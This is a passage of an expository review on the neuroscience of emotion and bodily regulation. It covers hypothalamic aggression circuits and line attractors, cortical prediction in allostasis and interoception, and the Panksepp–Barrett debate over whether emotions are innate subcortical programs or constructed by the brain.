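Stimulation avoids some of these problems because the animal's brain is intact and has developed normally. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews experiments by Lin and colleagues (2011), who used light to activate cells in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl) in male mice. The mice attacked females and even inanimate objects, which they would normally leave alone. Activating the surrounding regions didn't have this effect, so the attacks were not caused by light spreading to cells outside the VMHvl. Silencing the VMHvl stopped males from attacking other males.

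The VMHvl is therefore necessary for these natural attacks, and activity in it can be enough to start one, provided other parts of the brain can find the target and guide the bite. Bard's cats, which lacked those parts, sometimes bit themselves. The mice attacked targets they should have recognised as wrong, which suggests that strong hypothalamic activity can outweigh information from elsewhere in the brain about whether to attack.

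The effect also depends on the strength of the stimulation. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes an experiment on VMHvl cells that have a receptor for oestrogen. Weak stimulation made males mount other mice, stronger stimulation produced a mixture of mounting and attack, and the strongest produced attack alone. So one genetically defined group of cells can contribute to two innate behaviours, depending on how active it is. That complicates the idea that each innate task has its own cell type, although the group may contain several finer types.

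Older experiments cast doubt on whether hypothalamic stimulation produces anything like an emotion. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, recounts how the psychiatrist Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats with an electric current. The cats showed emotional reactions that were unrelated to their surroundings and ended as soon as the current stopped. Cats that were drinking milk kept drinking during the reactions. Masserman compared the reactions to the twitch of an electrically stimulated muscle.

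He also saw emotional behaviour after removing the hypothalamus, which seems to contradict Bard. But Bard's cats had already lost the cortex and striatum. In a cat that still has them, signals from the cortex could reach the periaqueductal grey and organise rage without the hypothalamus. If so, the hypothalamus is one place where the response can start, and the circuits that carry it out lie lower down.

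### A hypothalamic state that outlasts its cause

Masserman's current may have excited many kinds of cell and passing fibres together, so his cats' behaviour is weak evidence of how the hypothalamus works naturally. Nair and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, recorded from the mouse VMHvl and found a pattern of activity across many cells that built up slowly during an encounter and persisted between attacks. Its level distinguished calmer phases from more violent ones, even when the mouse wasn't interacting with the intruder.

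A line attractor is a set of stable activity levels, arranged along a line, at any of which a network can rest. Inputs push the network along the line, and it stays roughly where they leave it. A simple equation gives the idea, where x is the level of the state and τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how slowly the level fades:

rate of change of x = input − x/τ

After t seconds without input, x falls to e^(−t/τ) of its starting value. As an invented example, suppose an encounter raises x to 10 and the intruder then withdraws for 30 seconds. If τ is 1 second, x falls almost to zero. If τ is 100 seconds, x falls only to about 7.4, so a second encounter starts from a higher level than the first. The attractor is "approximate" because x still fades slowly.

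Recordings alone can't show that the cells maintain this state themselves, since a persistent signal from elsewhere could produce the same activity. Vinograd and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They first found that similar activity appears when a mouse fights and when it watches other mice fight. They then used light to stimulate selected cells while mice watched a fight. When they stimulated cells that contribute to the attractor, the activity persisted after each pulse and built up over successive pulses. This is good evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus help maintain the state, although the rest of the brain was still connected and could have contributed.

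In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a related line attractor in female mice, in VMHvl cells that control readiness to mate. The activity rose during mating and persisted through pauses, which may keep the female aroused until the male resumes. Its level also tracked differences in receptivity between animals. The attractor appeared and disappeared over days with the oestrus cycle, so reproductive state seems to affect whether the circuit can sustain the activity.

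These results show that the hypothalamus can accumulate inputs and hold a graded motive for some time after they stop, so it does more than produce reflexes or relay commands from the cortex. This persistence isn't learning from scratch, since the activity fades and the circuit may have had its purpose from the start. But Nair and colleagues note that researchers had already found line attractors in the cortex and hippocampus, where they contribute to decisions and maps of space. The two proposed subsystems therefore share a way of processing information, and any difference between them has to lie in what they use it for and how they acquire it.

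### Emotions evoked in people

People can say what stimulation feels like, but surgeons place electrodes only where treatment requires them. Chen and Macosko cite reports of extreme generosity and déjà vu, in addition to the cases of despair and shame, after stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. In the best-known case, from 1999, a woman being treated for Parkinson's disease became deeply sad within seconds of stimulation and recovered soon after her doctors turned off the current. The electrode was in the substantia nigra, which is hard to assign to either subsystem.

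Stimulating the learning subsystem can also evoke emotions. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites a study in which fear made up 84.4% of the emotional responses to stimulation of the temporal lobe, mostly from the amygdala and hippocampus. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, current in the amygdala made two people euphoric, and one of them pictured places from his childhood and landscapes he had never seen. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) reports depressed feelings in three patients from stimulation at seven electrode contacts, four in the hippocampus and three in the insula.

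Byrnes's model can explain emotions evoked by stimulating either the learning part or the steering part, because stimulating a learned predictor in the amygdala could trigger the innate circuit below it. So the place where a current evokes an emotion doesn't show where the emotion arises. A current also spreads to nearby cells and along fibres, and all these patients had a cortex that could respond. The hypothalamus seems particularly unlikely to produce shame alone, since an ashamed person usually has some idea of how they appear to others. The electrode might have activated an innate feeling of shame, or caused a more general distress that the patient's cortex interpreted as shame.

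## Is the body regulated by predictions made in the cortex?

Animals regulate their bodies partly by prediction, and the cortex probably supplies some of the predictions. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist, and her colleagues make the stronger claim that certain areas of the cortex predict what the body will need, and that these predictions act as commands to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The anatomy is consistent with this, but there is little direct evidence for it. If the cortex does set the body's targets, it performs a function that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem.

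### Correcting a deviation or preparing for it

In its simplest form, homeostasis corrects changes after they happen. When the body cools, sensors detect the change and a reflex makes the animal shiver until it is warm again. In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term allostasis for regulation that anticipates needs. *Stratodynamics* gives three examples: cortisol rises before waking, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the pancreas can release insulin at the sight or smell of food, before any sugar reaches the blood.

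Anticipation doesn't always require learning. The daily clock in the hypothalamus could by itself raise cortisol before waking, whereas an animal has to learn which sights mean food before they can trigger insulin. Learned anticipation doesn't require a mammalian cortex. *When prediction fails* describes an experiment in which European sea bass saw a cue one minute before a stressful event. The warning made the fish react less and release less cortisol.

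Sterling later argued, notably in a 2012 paper, that allostasis should replace homeostasis. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* recounts his objections that the body doesn't hold its variables at constant set points and that feedback alone can't explain how much animals anticipate. Critics replied that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who developed the idea of homeostasis, already knew that the body's variables change. Some researchers now speak of "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis instead.

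The two kinds of regulation can work together. A heating timer raises a thermostat's setting before a family wakes up, and the thermostat then heats the house to the new setting. Byrnes's toy model of digestive enzymes combines them in a similar way. He and Barrett agree that learned predictions help to regulate the body, but they disagree about where the brain makes the most important predictions and how far the circuits below can override them.

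### Commands from the visceromotor cortex

In *Interoceptive predictions in the brain*, Barrett and Simmons (2015) base their account on differences in the layers of the cortex. Most sensory cortex has a well-developed fourth layer, which amplifies signals from the thalamus and spreads them through the tissue. Agranular cortex lacks a full fourth layer. It has many cells with long fibres in its deep layers but few in its upper layers.

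Several agranular areas control the internal organs, so anatomists call them visceromotor. They include parts of the cingulate cortex, the rear of the orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and the lower front part of the insula. In macaques, many of them send fibres to the hypothalamus. Barrett and Simmons propose that these areas use past experience to estimate what the body will soon need and what resources it has, and then send out two signals at once.

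The visceromotor areas of the cortex send out two signals. One goes down to the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord, and adjusts the body. The other goes to the middle and rear of the insula, the main cortical area for interoception, and predicts the sensations the adjustment should cause. Signals from the body reach the same part of the insula through the brainstem and thalamus. The insula computes the difference between the predicted and actual signals, called the prediction error, and sends it back to the visceromotor areas.

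Barrett and Simmons infer the direction of these signals from a rule that Helen Barbas and Nancy Rempel-Clower published in 1997 after tracing fibres in macaques. Fibres from less layered to more layered cortex mostly start in deep layers and end in upper ones, while fibres in the opposite direction mostly do the reverse. Barrett and Simmons interpret the first set as carrying predictions and the second as carrying errors. The tracing supports the rule about layers, but it can't show what information the fibres carry.

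The model extends a theory of movement by Karl Friston and colleagues, in which the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of how the body will feel once it has moved, and reflexes move the body to match it. Friston and colleagues relied partly on the view that the motor cortex is agranular, meaning that it lacks a fourth layer. Barrett and Simmons point out that Barbas and García-Cabezas have since found a fourth layer there in macaques, but think the theory still holds because that layer is less developed than the one in the touch area to which the motor cortex projects.

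The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed a related theory of feeling, but according to *Increasing Our Insular World View*, he and Hugo Critchley proposed the front of the insula as the natural place for the comparison. Barrett and Simmons put the comparison further back in the insula and treat the lower front part as a source of predictions. Recordings from the separate layers of that lower front part could help to show whether it makes the comparison or the predictions.

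### Weighing a prediction against the senses

Signals from the internal organs are noisy, so the brain has reason not to trust them completely. Theories of this kind assume that it weights each source of information by its precision, or reliability. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (prediction weight × prediction + sensory weight × sensed value) / (prediction weight + sensory weight)

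Suppose the brain expects a heart rate of 90 beats a minute, with a weight of 3, and the body signals 70, with a weight of 1. The estimate is the weighted average, (3 × 90 + 1 × 70) / 4 = 85. The person would perceive a heart rate much closer to the expected one than to the real one.

| Weight on the predicted 90 | Weight on the sensed 70 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 85 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 |

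We can also calculate the estimate by starting with the prediction and adding a share of the error. In the first row, the share is one quarter and the error is 70 − 90 = −20, so the estimate is 90 − 5 = 85. The learning rule in Byrnes's model has the same form, with the learning rate in place of the share of the weight. But Byrnes's rule changes a predictor's future output, whereas this formula estimates the body's current state.

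Barrett and Simmons argue that the visceromotor areas respond only weakly to errors because they lack the layers that would amplify those errors. The predictions these areas make should therefore change more slowly than the body does. In one study they cite, the middle insula responded less to pictures of food as blood glucose rose, while the response of the front of the insula stayed the same. That fits a stable prediction at the front, although the front might just not receive much information about glucose.

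### Making the body fit the prediction

The brain can reduce a prediction error by revising the prediction, by giving the incoming signal less weight, or by changing the body so that the prediction becomes true. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston say that the brain changes the body by sending down predictions that act as set points for reflexes in the lower parts of the nervous system.

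Suppose someone about to run has a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute and the cortex predicts 90. A reflex circuit compares the two and speeds up the heart. If it closes half the remaining gap each second, the rate rises to 80, then 85, then 87.5, and the error falls from 20 to 2.5. The cortex has raised the heart rate without sending a separate command, and the blood supply is ready when the running starts.

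This works only if the brain doesn't at first give too much weight to the sensed heart rate of 70. If it did, it would lower the prediction towards 70 and the heart would never speed up. The visceromotor areas are supposedly insensitive to error, which would help the prediction work as a command.

Such a prediction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary motor command, because both leave the cortex before the heart speeds up and cause it to speed up. The second signal, to the insula, offers a better test because it should represent the expected sensation and reduce the response when that sensation arrives.

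The body's responses can clearly follow learned expectations. *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference* cites Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at signals for food, and studies in which people learned to raise or lower their own heart rate and blood pressure. These studies show that learning can control the internal organs, but a learned predictor in the amygdala would explain Pavlov's result as easily as one in the cortex.

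### A network in human brain scans

In *Evidence for a large-scale brain system supporting allostasis and interoception in humans* (Kleckner, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), Barrett's group looked for these connections in people. They first collected tracing studies, mostly in macaques, that showed which of the proposed regions send fibres to one another. They then scanned resting people and measured the functional connectivity between these regions.

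In a sample of 280 people, activity in the rear of the insula correlated with activity in every visceromotor area studied. The regions formed two overlapping networks, already known as the default mode network and the salience network. A second sample of 270 people gave nearly the same maps. Activity in a part of the parietal cortex with no known role in controlling the organs did not correlate with activity in the subcortical regions, so the correlations weren't just due to the whole brain fluctuating together.

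A third sample of 41 people viewed 90 emotionally evocative photographs. The researchers measured each person's skin conductance, which increases with sweating, and asked how aroused they felt. In people with stronger connectivity between the rear insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, reported arousal matched the skin response more closely (P = 0.003). This correlation links the network to a measure of how well people sense their bodies, but it doesn't show that either region was making predictions.

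Zhang, Chen and colleagues, again including Barrett, repeated the work with a more powerful scanner, which shows small brainstem nuclei more clearly (*Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, 2025).

| | Kleckner and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 3 tesla | 7 tesla |
| People scanned | 280, 270 and 41 | 90 |
| Scan at rest | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
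| Starting regions | 7 cortical, and the amygdala | 7 cortical, 14 subcortical |
| Links known from animals but not found | 5 (8%) | Under 4% |

All five links missing from the first study join the cortex or amygdala to the hypothalamus or brainstem, so they would cross Byrnes's boundary. Kleckner and colleagues attribute the gaps to poor signals from small regions close to pulsing blood vessels and fluid. The later study supports this explanation, because it missed a different set of links, two between the cortex and the brainstem and three between the hypothalamus and nuclei in the brainstem. Those last three certainly exist in animals and carry signals that control the organs, so even a 7 tesla scan can miss important connections.

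A 96% match is also easier to reach than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues accepted weak correlations if they appeared reliably when the researchers resampled their participants, and they found correlations between some regions with no known direct connection. For example, the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's relay for vision, correlated with several visceromotor areas to which it sends few or no fibres. Indirect routes may explain these correlations, but if so, a correlation can't confirm that two regions are directly connected.

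Some of the tracing data don't fit the model well. Kleckner and colleagues report that several studies in monkeys found no direct fibres from the subgenual cingulate cortex (area 25) or the pregenual area just in front of it to the middle or rear insula. On Barrett and Simmons's account, both areas should send predictions to the insula. Kleckner and colleagues suggest that humans may have connections that monkeys lack, and cite a scanning study that found weak ones. The predictions could also reach the middle or rear insula indirectly, through the middle cingulate or front insula, which do project there.

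### Current and future hunger in the mouse insula

Recordings from individual cells can show more directly whether the cortex represents a future bodily state. In *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020) imaged cells in the insula of hungry or thirsty mice. As the mice ate or drank, the background pattern of activity across these cells changed gradually, tracking the body's return to normal even when the animals' behaviour changed.

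The researchers then activated hunger or thirst neurons in mice that had already eaten or drunk their fill. Andermann, one of the researchers, reports in a 2021 talk, *Estimation of current and future physiological states in insular cortex*, that the mice again responded to the cue by seeking food or water, as in the group's earlier work on hunger. But the background activity in the insula didn't depend on those neurons, so it reflected the full stomach more than the artificial hunger.

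When a hungry mouse saw a cue for food, by contrast, the pattern in its insula shifted quickly and briefly towards the one that appears after eating. *Cortical estimation of current and future bodily states* (Livneh, 2020) reports that in full mice made artificially hungry, the pattern moved past the one for their current fullness, as if it represented the state that another meal would produce. Since the mice had to learn what the cue meant, this is good evidence that the cortex holds a learned prediction about the body.

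The prediction may not come mainly from the visceromotor cortex, where Barrett and Simmons place its source. Livneh and colleagues' circuit mapping suggests that the insula combines signals from the organs with signals about food from the amygdala, and that hypothalamic neurons gate the food signals, partly through the hunger route via the paraventricular thalamus (PVT). In this case, the steering subsystem helps determine which learned information reaches the insula.

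Recordings also do not show that the prediction changes the body. *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis* (Litvak, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from a group that includes Livneh, addresses this gap. The group found a short burst of activity in the insula just before a meal began, and they report that this burst is essential for the early release of insulin and for normal insulin, glucose and fat levels after the meal. If the result holds up, it will support the claim that the cortex regulates the body by prediction much more strongly than the scans do. It concerns only one organ system, though, and the circuits that release insulin could still adjust or block the cortical signal.

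### Speeding up the heart from outside

If the brain constantly compares expected with actual signals from the body, a bodily change that the brain didn't cause should affect it. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested this with a light-controlled pacemaker. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle cells of mice, and fitted the mice with small vests that held a light over the chest. Every two seconds, the light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

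| Test | Danger | Effect of the fast heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber with pacing on one side only | None | Mice didn't avoid that side |
| Raised maze with open and walled arms | Exposure | Less time in the open arms |
| Open arena | Exposure | Less time in the centre |
| Pressing a lever for water | None | Normal pressing |
| Same lever, with a shock after 10% of presses | Shock | Slower pressing; 3 of 8 mice didn't finish |

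The fast heartbeat alone wasn't unpleasant enough for mice to avoid it, but it made them more cautious when there was something to fear. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range, had no such effect. Hsueh and colleagues infer that the brain combines the signal from the heart with information about the surroundings.

Cells in the rear of the insula fired more while the heart was beating fast. The researchers inhibited this area during the lever task, with six mice in each group. When there was a risk of shock, all six mice with an inhibited insula completed all 50 presses, but only one of the control mice did. Inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex made no difference. Without the pacing, inhibiting the insula changed neither anxiety nor heart rate.

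These results show that the insula helps turn a bodily signal into cautious behaviour. Barrett and Simmons's model can explain this, since a heartbeat that the cortex hadn't predicted should cause a prediction error in the rear insula. But the insula would also become more active if it simply tracked heart rate. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could warn the mouse with a learned cue before some bursts of pacing. If the insula computes errors, it should respond less to an expected burst than to an identical unexpected one.

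The lack of any effect in the medial prefrontal cortex is a mild problem for the model, which includes parts of this region among the areas that receive errors and revise predictions. Other visceromotor areas might do this in the task. Hsueh and colleagues tested behaviour, so their result doesn't show whether the prefrontal areas help control the heart.

### Objections to cortical command

The scanning studies can't show which region drives which. If activity in the cingulate cortex and the hypothalamus rises and falls together, the cortex may drive the hypothalamus, the hypothalamus may drive the cortex, or a third region may drive both. Barrett's group can reply that tracing studies provide the evidence for direction, and Dum and colleagues' work with rabies virus does show short routes from the cortex to the adrenal gland. But many of the traced connections run both ways. Tracing a descending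 fibre also doesn't show whether its signal is a prediction, an ordinary command or one of several inputs that jointly determine the response.

Kleckner and colleagues acknowledge that the computations in their network are beyond the scope of the study. In the Discover magazine article *Is "Allostasis" The Brain's Essential Function?*, Neuroskeptic (2017) asked how much of the paper was evidence and how much was speculation. The connectivity findings replicated well, so the question applies mainly to the conclusion that allostasis is at the core of everything these networks do.

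Direct evidence for the proposed signals is also limited. Litvak and colleagues wrote that few experiments had causally linked interoceptive predictions to control of the body. Imaging studies often use the model to interpret their results without testing it, as *Hemispheric divergence of interoceptive processing across psychiatric disorders* acknowledges doing. *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, a 2022 paper from Barrett's group, still describes the path of the predictions as a hypothesis.

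The theory also doesn't yet specify enough numbers. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* is sympathetic to the approach, but notes that anyone who equates allostasis with this kind of inference would have to specify the brain's internal model, the errors and their precision. Without independent measurements of precision, a theorist could explain almost any perceived heart rate by choosing suitable weights. In the worked example, different weights could produce any estimate from 70 to 90.

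Basic regulation also survives the loss of the cortex, as in the decorticate rats and the children with hydranencephaly. Their hearts, lungs and guts must work without cortical predictions, so the brainstem must do more than carry out instructions from the cortex, at least in animals whose brains developed without one.

Barrett and her colleagues could reply that different structures can sometimes do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. This is plausible, but it makes the cortex's contribution harder to test. A better defence is that the cortex mainly improves preparation. An animal without a cortex could still correct low blood sugar or a falling temperature, but it would respond late when only a learned cue warned of the change. A laboratory rat with constant food and warmth rarely needs such warnings, so its survival without a cortex shows little about whether the cortex helps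 the body prepare. Litvak and colleagues' results fit this smaller role, since the burst in the insula affected how well the body handled a meal.

### Who sets the targets, and who judges the prediction?

Even if the cortex predicted bodily states very well, something would still have to make some states better than others. An accurate forecast that blood sugar will fall dangerously low doesn't by itself give the animal a reason to prevent it. In Byrnes's model, innate circuits determine which states are better. These circuits seem to have a smaller role in Seth and Friston's account, because the cortex's predictions serve as the set points.

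The two positions are closer if set points exist at more than one level. The cortex could raise the target for heart rate before a run, while circuits in the brainstem protect blood pressure and the oxygen supply, and limit how far the heart rate can change. The cortex would then choose temporary targets that serve more basic ones. It might have learned which temporary targets work, but it couldn't have learned from scratch that running out of oxygen is bad, because an animal that runs out may die before it can learn from the experience.

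A defender of cortical control could say that the basic targets are also predictions, built in by evolution. The brain would "expect" a body temperature of about 37 degrees and act to produce it. Prediction would then explain all of the regulation, but unlike an ordinary prediction, this one must not adapt to experience. It must keep the body warm even if days in the cold repeatedly prove it wrong. A fixed expectation like this is a steering target. If it is in the cortex, some steering content is there too, and Byrnes has drawn the boundary between the learning and steering parts in the wrong place.

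The salt experiment suggests that at least some basic targets come from outside the learned predictions, since the rats could have learned from experience that salt was coming but not that it had become good.

The second difficulty is that a prediction that changes the body can make itself true. Suppose the cortex predicts a heart rate of 90 in someone who is sitting quietly and needs only 70. If reflexes then raise the heart rate to 90, the error disappears. The prediction was accurate, but it wasted energy. Byrnes's toy model has a similar weakness as long as an innate circuit keeps accepting the predictor's output, and he relies on overrides to correct it.

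To explain depression, Barrett and Simmons suggest that in some people abnormal visceromotor areas constantly predict a need for more energy to meet stress. Over time this could disrupt the hormonal feedback that limits cortisol, keep cortisol high and promote inflammation. If they are right, minimising prediction error isn't enough to stop the brain from repeatedly making predictions that harm the body.

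Other predictions might provide the missing check. A needlessly fast heart could raise blood pressure above what the brain expects, and the resulting error could lead the brain to lower the heart rate. But the brain could also remove that error by learning to expect high blood pressure. Something has to determine which expectation changes, and an innate circuit that keeps blood pressure within a certain range would do so.

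Hsueh and colleagues' pacemaker could help show what trains the predictor. Researchers could play a sound before each burst of fast pacing and, after many pairings, measure the mouse's heart rate between the sound and the burst. If the brain learns only to predict what will happen, and its predictions act as commands, the heart should speed up after the sound. If the brain instead learns from a circuit that returns the heart rate to a target, the heart should slow down before the burst. Slowing would show that something in the brain registers the fast heartbeat as an error, even when the sound reliably predicts it. Repeating the test in mice without a cortex would show whether that error signal comes from below the cortex.

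## Are emotions innate subcortical programs or constructed by the cortex?

Circuits below the cortex can produce innate reactions such as freezing, attack and laughter, but these reactions don't correspond one to one with the emotions people name, such as fear and anger. Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist best known for defending innate emotions, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of his main critics, could each accept much of that. They disagree about how many emotional states are innate, what produces the feelings, and whether a reaction without a learned concept is an emotion.

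The answer affects how much the steering subsystem has to supply. In Panksepp's account, it supplies at least seven kinds of emotional state. In Barrett's, the innate part may be little more than feeling pleasant or unpleasant and more or less aroused, with the rest learned.

### Four meanings of "emotion"

Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, lists seven primary emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. Each is an innate circuit, concentrated below the cortex and similar in all mammals. It produces a characteristic behaviour and, he held, a feeling. He used capitals to distinguish his terms from the everyday words, according to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), which applies his theory to psychiatry. He called these systems the primary process, with learning as the secondary process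 and thought as the tertiary process. He believed that most everyday emotions mix all three.

Panksepp didn't think the emotional systems start with much knowledge of the world, and *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (Panksepp, 2007) describes them as "largely objectless" at first. A rat initially fears pain, sudden sounds and the smell of a cat, but learns to fear the sight of a cat only after a threatening experience. Panksepp also compared the association cortex at birth to a computer's random access memory, which is close to Byrnes's idea of learning from scratch.

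Barrett sees an emotion as an event that the brain makes by categorising. *Of Mice and Men*, her 2007 reply to Panksepp with Lindquist and colleagues, starts from core affect, a continuous sense of how pleasant or unpleasant things are. It compares core affect to light, whose wavelengths vary smoothly although people see separate colours. On this account, learned concepts divide affect into episodes of anger or fear in a similar way. The paper argues that affect and concept shape each other from the start, so people don't first have a feeling and then label it.

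Saying that the cortex constructs emotions simplifies Barrett's view. She and her colleagues expect widely distributed networks, including subcortical regions, to produce each episode of emotion, and they deny that emotions are located in the cortex. They also think that different sets of neurons may produce anger on different occasions.

Joseph LeDoux, who helped trace the amygdala's role in learning about threats, reserves words such as "fear" for conscious feelings. In a 2016 paper with the psychiatrist Daniel Pine, he distinguished the circuits that control defensive behaviour and bodily responses from those that produce the feeling of fear. In 2017, he and the philosopher Richard Brown proposed that conscious emotions arise in the same cortical networks as other conscious experiences, and that subcortical survival circuits provide unconscious input to those networks. If this view is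 right, a drug that makes rats less timid might leave a patient feeling as anxious as before.

David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that researchers could compare emotions across species without first deciding what an animal feels. They defined an emotion functionally, as an internal state that a stimulus triggers and that influences many behaviours. Such a state varies in intensity, is positive or negative, outlasts its trigger, and carries over to new situations. The aggressive state that Anderson's group later found in the mouse hypothalamus has at least two of these features, since it builds up gradually and persists between attacks.

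Barrett also rejects the functional approach. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* (2017), she traces the view she opposes to an ancient belief that the mind consists of innate faculties, each with its own characteristic state.

The four definitions give different answers about a rat that freezes when it hears a tone it has learned to associate with a shock.

| | What "emotion" means | Does the rat have one? |
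|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | Activity of an innate circuit, including a raw feeling | Yes, and it feels it |
| Barrett | Affect categorised with a learned concept | Only if it has emotion concepts |
| LeDoux | A conscious feeling | The freezing doesn't tell us |
| Anderson and Adolphs | A lasting internal state that influences many behaviours | Yes, if the state has the right features |

### The argument over the seven systems

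Barrett argued in 2006 that research on human faces, bodies and brains had failed to find consistent signs of separate emotions. Panksepp replied that she had neglected the most relevant evidence, and that only about 2% of the research she cited concerned emotion in animals. He gave most weight to electrical stimulation of the brain because, unlike brain scans, it provides causal evidence.

Barrett and colleagues answered that the animal evidence doesn't establish seven emotions either.

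| System | Typical behaviour | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble wrestling | No well-established circuit |
| RAGE | Attack and threat | Behaviours too varied to form one category |
| FEAR | Freezing and fleeing | Circuit exists, but may not be emotional |
| SEEKING | Exploring and foraging | Circuit exists, but may not be emotional |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress calls after separation | Circuit exists, but may not be emotional |
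| CARE | Nursing, grooming and retrieving young | Circuit exists, but a distinct feeling is unproven |
| LUST | Mating | Circuit exists, but a distinct feeling is unproven |

A rat pup makes ultrasonic distress calls when it is separated from its mother, but it also gets cold. Barrett and colleagues cite work by Mark Blumberg, who asked whether the calls might be a by-product of how a cold pup breathes. Freezing is also ambiguous, because a rat might freeze from surprise, from general alarm, or to reduce its uncertainty about what is happening. Barrett and colleagues conclude that finding the circuit for a behaviour is not the same as finding the circuit for an emotion.

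They also dispute that stimulation gives consistent results. In experiments by Elliot Valenstein, rats ate food pellets when he stimulated the hypothalamus, but ignored the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat would eat. When he took the pellets away, some rats began to drink or gnaw wood, and kept doing so after he put the pellets back. The current had evidently not produced ordinary hunger. Barrett has continued to rely on this work. *Jaak Panksepp*, a page of notes to her later book *How Emotions Are Made*, quotes Valenstein on how variable the results are.

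Panksepp's theory can explain part of this. According to *Book review affective neuroscience*, which summarises his 1998 book, SEEKING makes an animal eager for rewards in general, so a stimulated rat might direct that eagerness at food or wood. It is less clear why such a rat would refuse the mash.

Barrett and colleagues also cite a 1978 study in which Halgren and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobe 3,495 times in 36 patients. Only 267 stimulations, about 8%, evoked any mental response, and only eight patients reported emotions. Patients' experiences depended more on their personality than on the electrode's location. This is weaker evidence against Panksepp, because his systems are concentrated in deeper regions. Byrnes would also expect learned content in the temporal lobe's cortex and hippocampus to differ from person to person.

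Coarse electrodes could cause some of the variability. A comment on the book review compares the periaqueductal grey to a switchboard, in which neighbouring groups of cells trigger different reactions and an electrode presses many of the buttons at once. The newer work on aggression supports this, since light directed at a small part of the mouse hypothalamus can reliably start an attack. But this doesn't show that Panksepp's seven systems exist. If stimulating still smaller groups of cells produces separate pieces of behaviour, FEAR might be the combined effect of many such groups.

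Panksepp's case for feelings rests on what animals will do to obtain or avoid brain stimulation. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) reports that rats work to stop stimulation that evokes an angry attack, but work to start stimulation that evokes the quiet bite of a predator. The two circuits therefore differ in their value to the animal as well as in the behaviour they produce, and counting bites alone would not reveal the difference in value.

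Barrett can interpret the difference as one between unpleasant and pleasant core affect. To test whether rats distinguish more than that, researchers could train them to press one lever during stimulation of a FEAR site and another during equally unpleasant stimulation of a PANIC site. If the rats then pressed the first lever when they smelled a cat and the second when separated from their companions, the two states would have to differ in more than unpleasantness.

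LeDoux could still say that the rats might distinguish the states without consciously feeling them. Panksepp called the idea that higher regions turn emotional arousal into feeling a "second best" hypothesis, because it adds a step. This objection is fairly weak, since the brain adds steps to many processes. Barrett and colleagues also cite cases in which stimulation made people laugh without pleasure, so a reaction can occur without its usual feeling. But an electrode on the pathway that controls the laughing muscles could cause laughter without activating an emotional system.

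Panksepp and LeDoux disagreed partly about what science can establish. In *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, Panksepp objects to LeDoux's remark that "We will never know what an animal feels" and calls it a bias inherited from behaviourism. In the last year of his life, he also worked with three other researchers to try to bring affective and cognitive accounts together in *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017).

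### Looking for emotions in human brain scans

In 2012, Kristen Lindquist, Tor Wager, Barrett and others combined nearly 100 imaging studies, with almost 1,300 participants, to test whether each emotion has its own brain region. They found no region that responded consistently and exclusively to one emotion. The amygdala, for example, was often active in studies of fear, but other emotions and unfamiliar stimuli activated it too.

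An emotion might still have a recognisable pattern spread across many regions. In 2015, Wager, Barrett and others reanalysed 148 studies with 2,159 participants. Their statistical model identified which of five emotions a study had examined (fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness) with 66% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. Accuracy for individual emotions ranged from 43% to 86%. The patterns included cortical and subcortical regions, and no single system separated all five emotions. But the model classified whole studies, so the result doesn't show that it could recognise one person's fear on one occasion.

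Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Timothy Johnson and Barrett argued in 2017 that patterns of this kind are statistical summaries, not fingerprints. A summary can separate two groups even if it describes none of their members. Suppose fear and anger are equally common, and each region in a set is active in 60% of fear episodes and 40% of anger episodes, independently of the others. A classifier labels an episode "fear" whenever more than half of the regions are active.

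| Regions in the set | Correct answers | Fear episodes with every region active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 11 | 75% | 0.4% |
| 101 | About 98% | Practically none |

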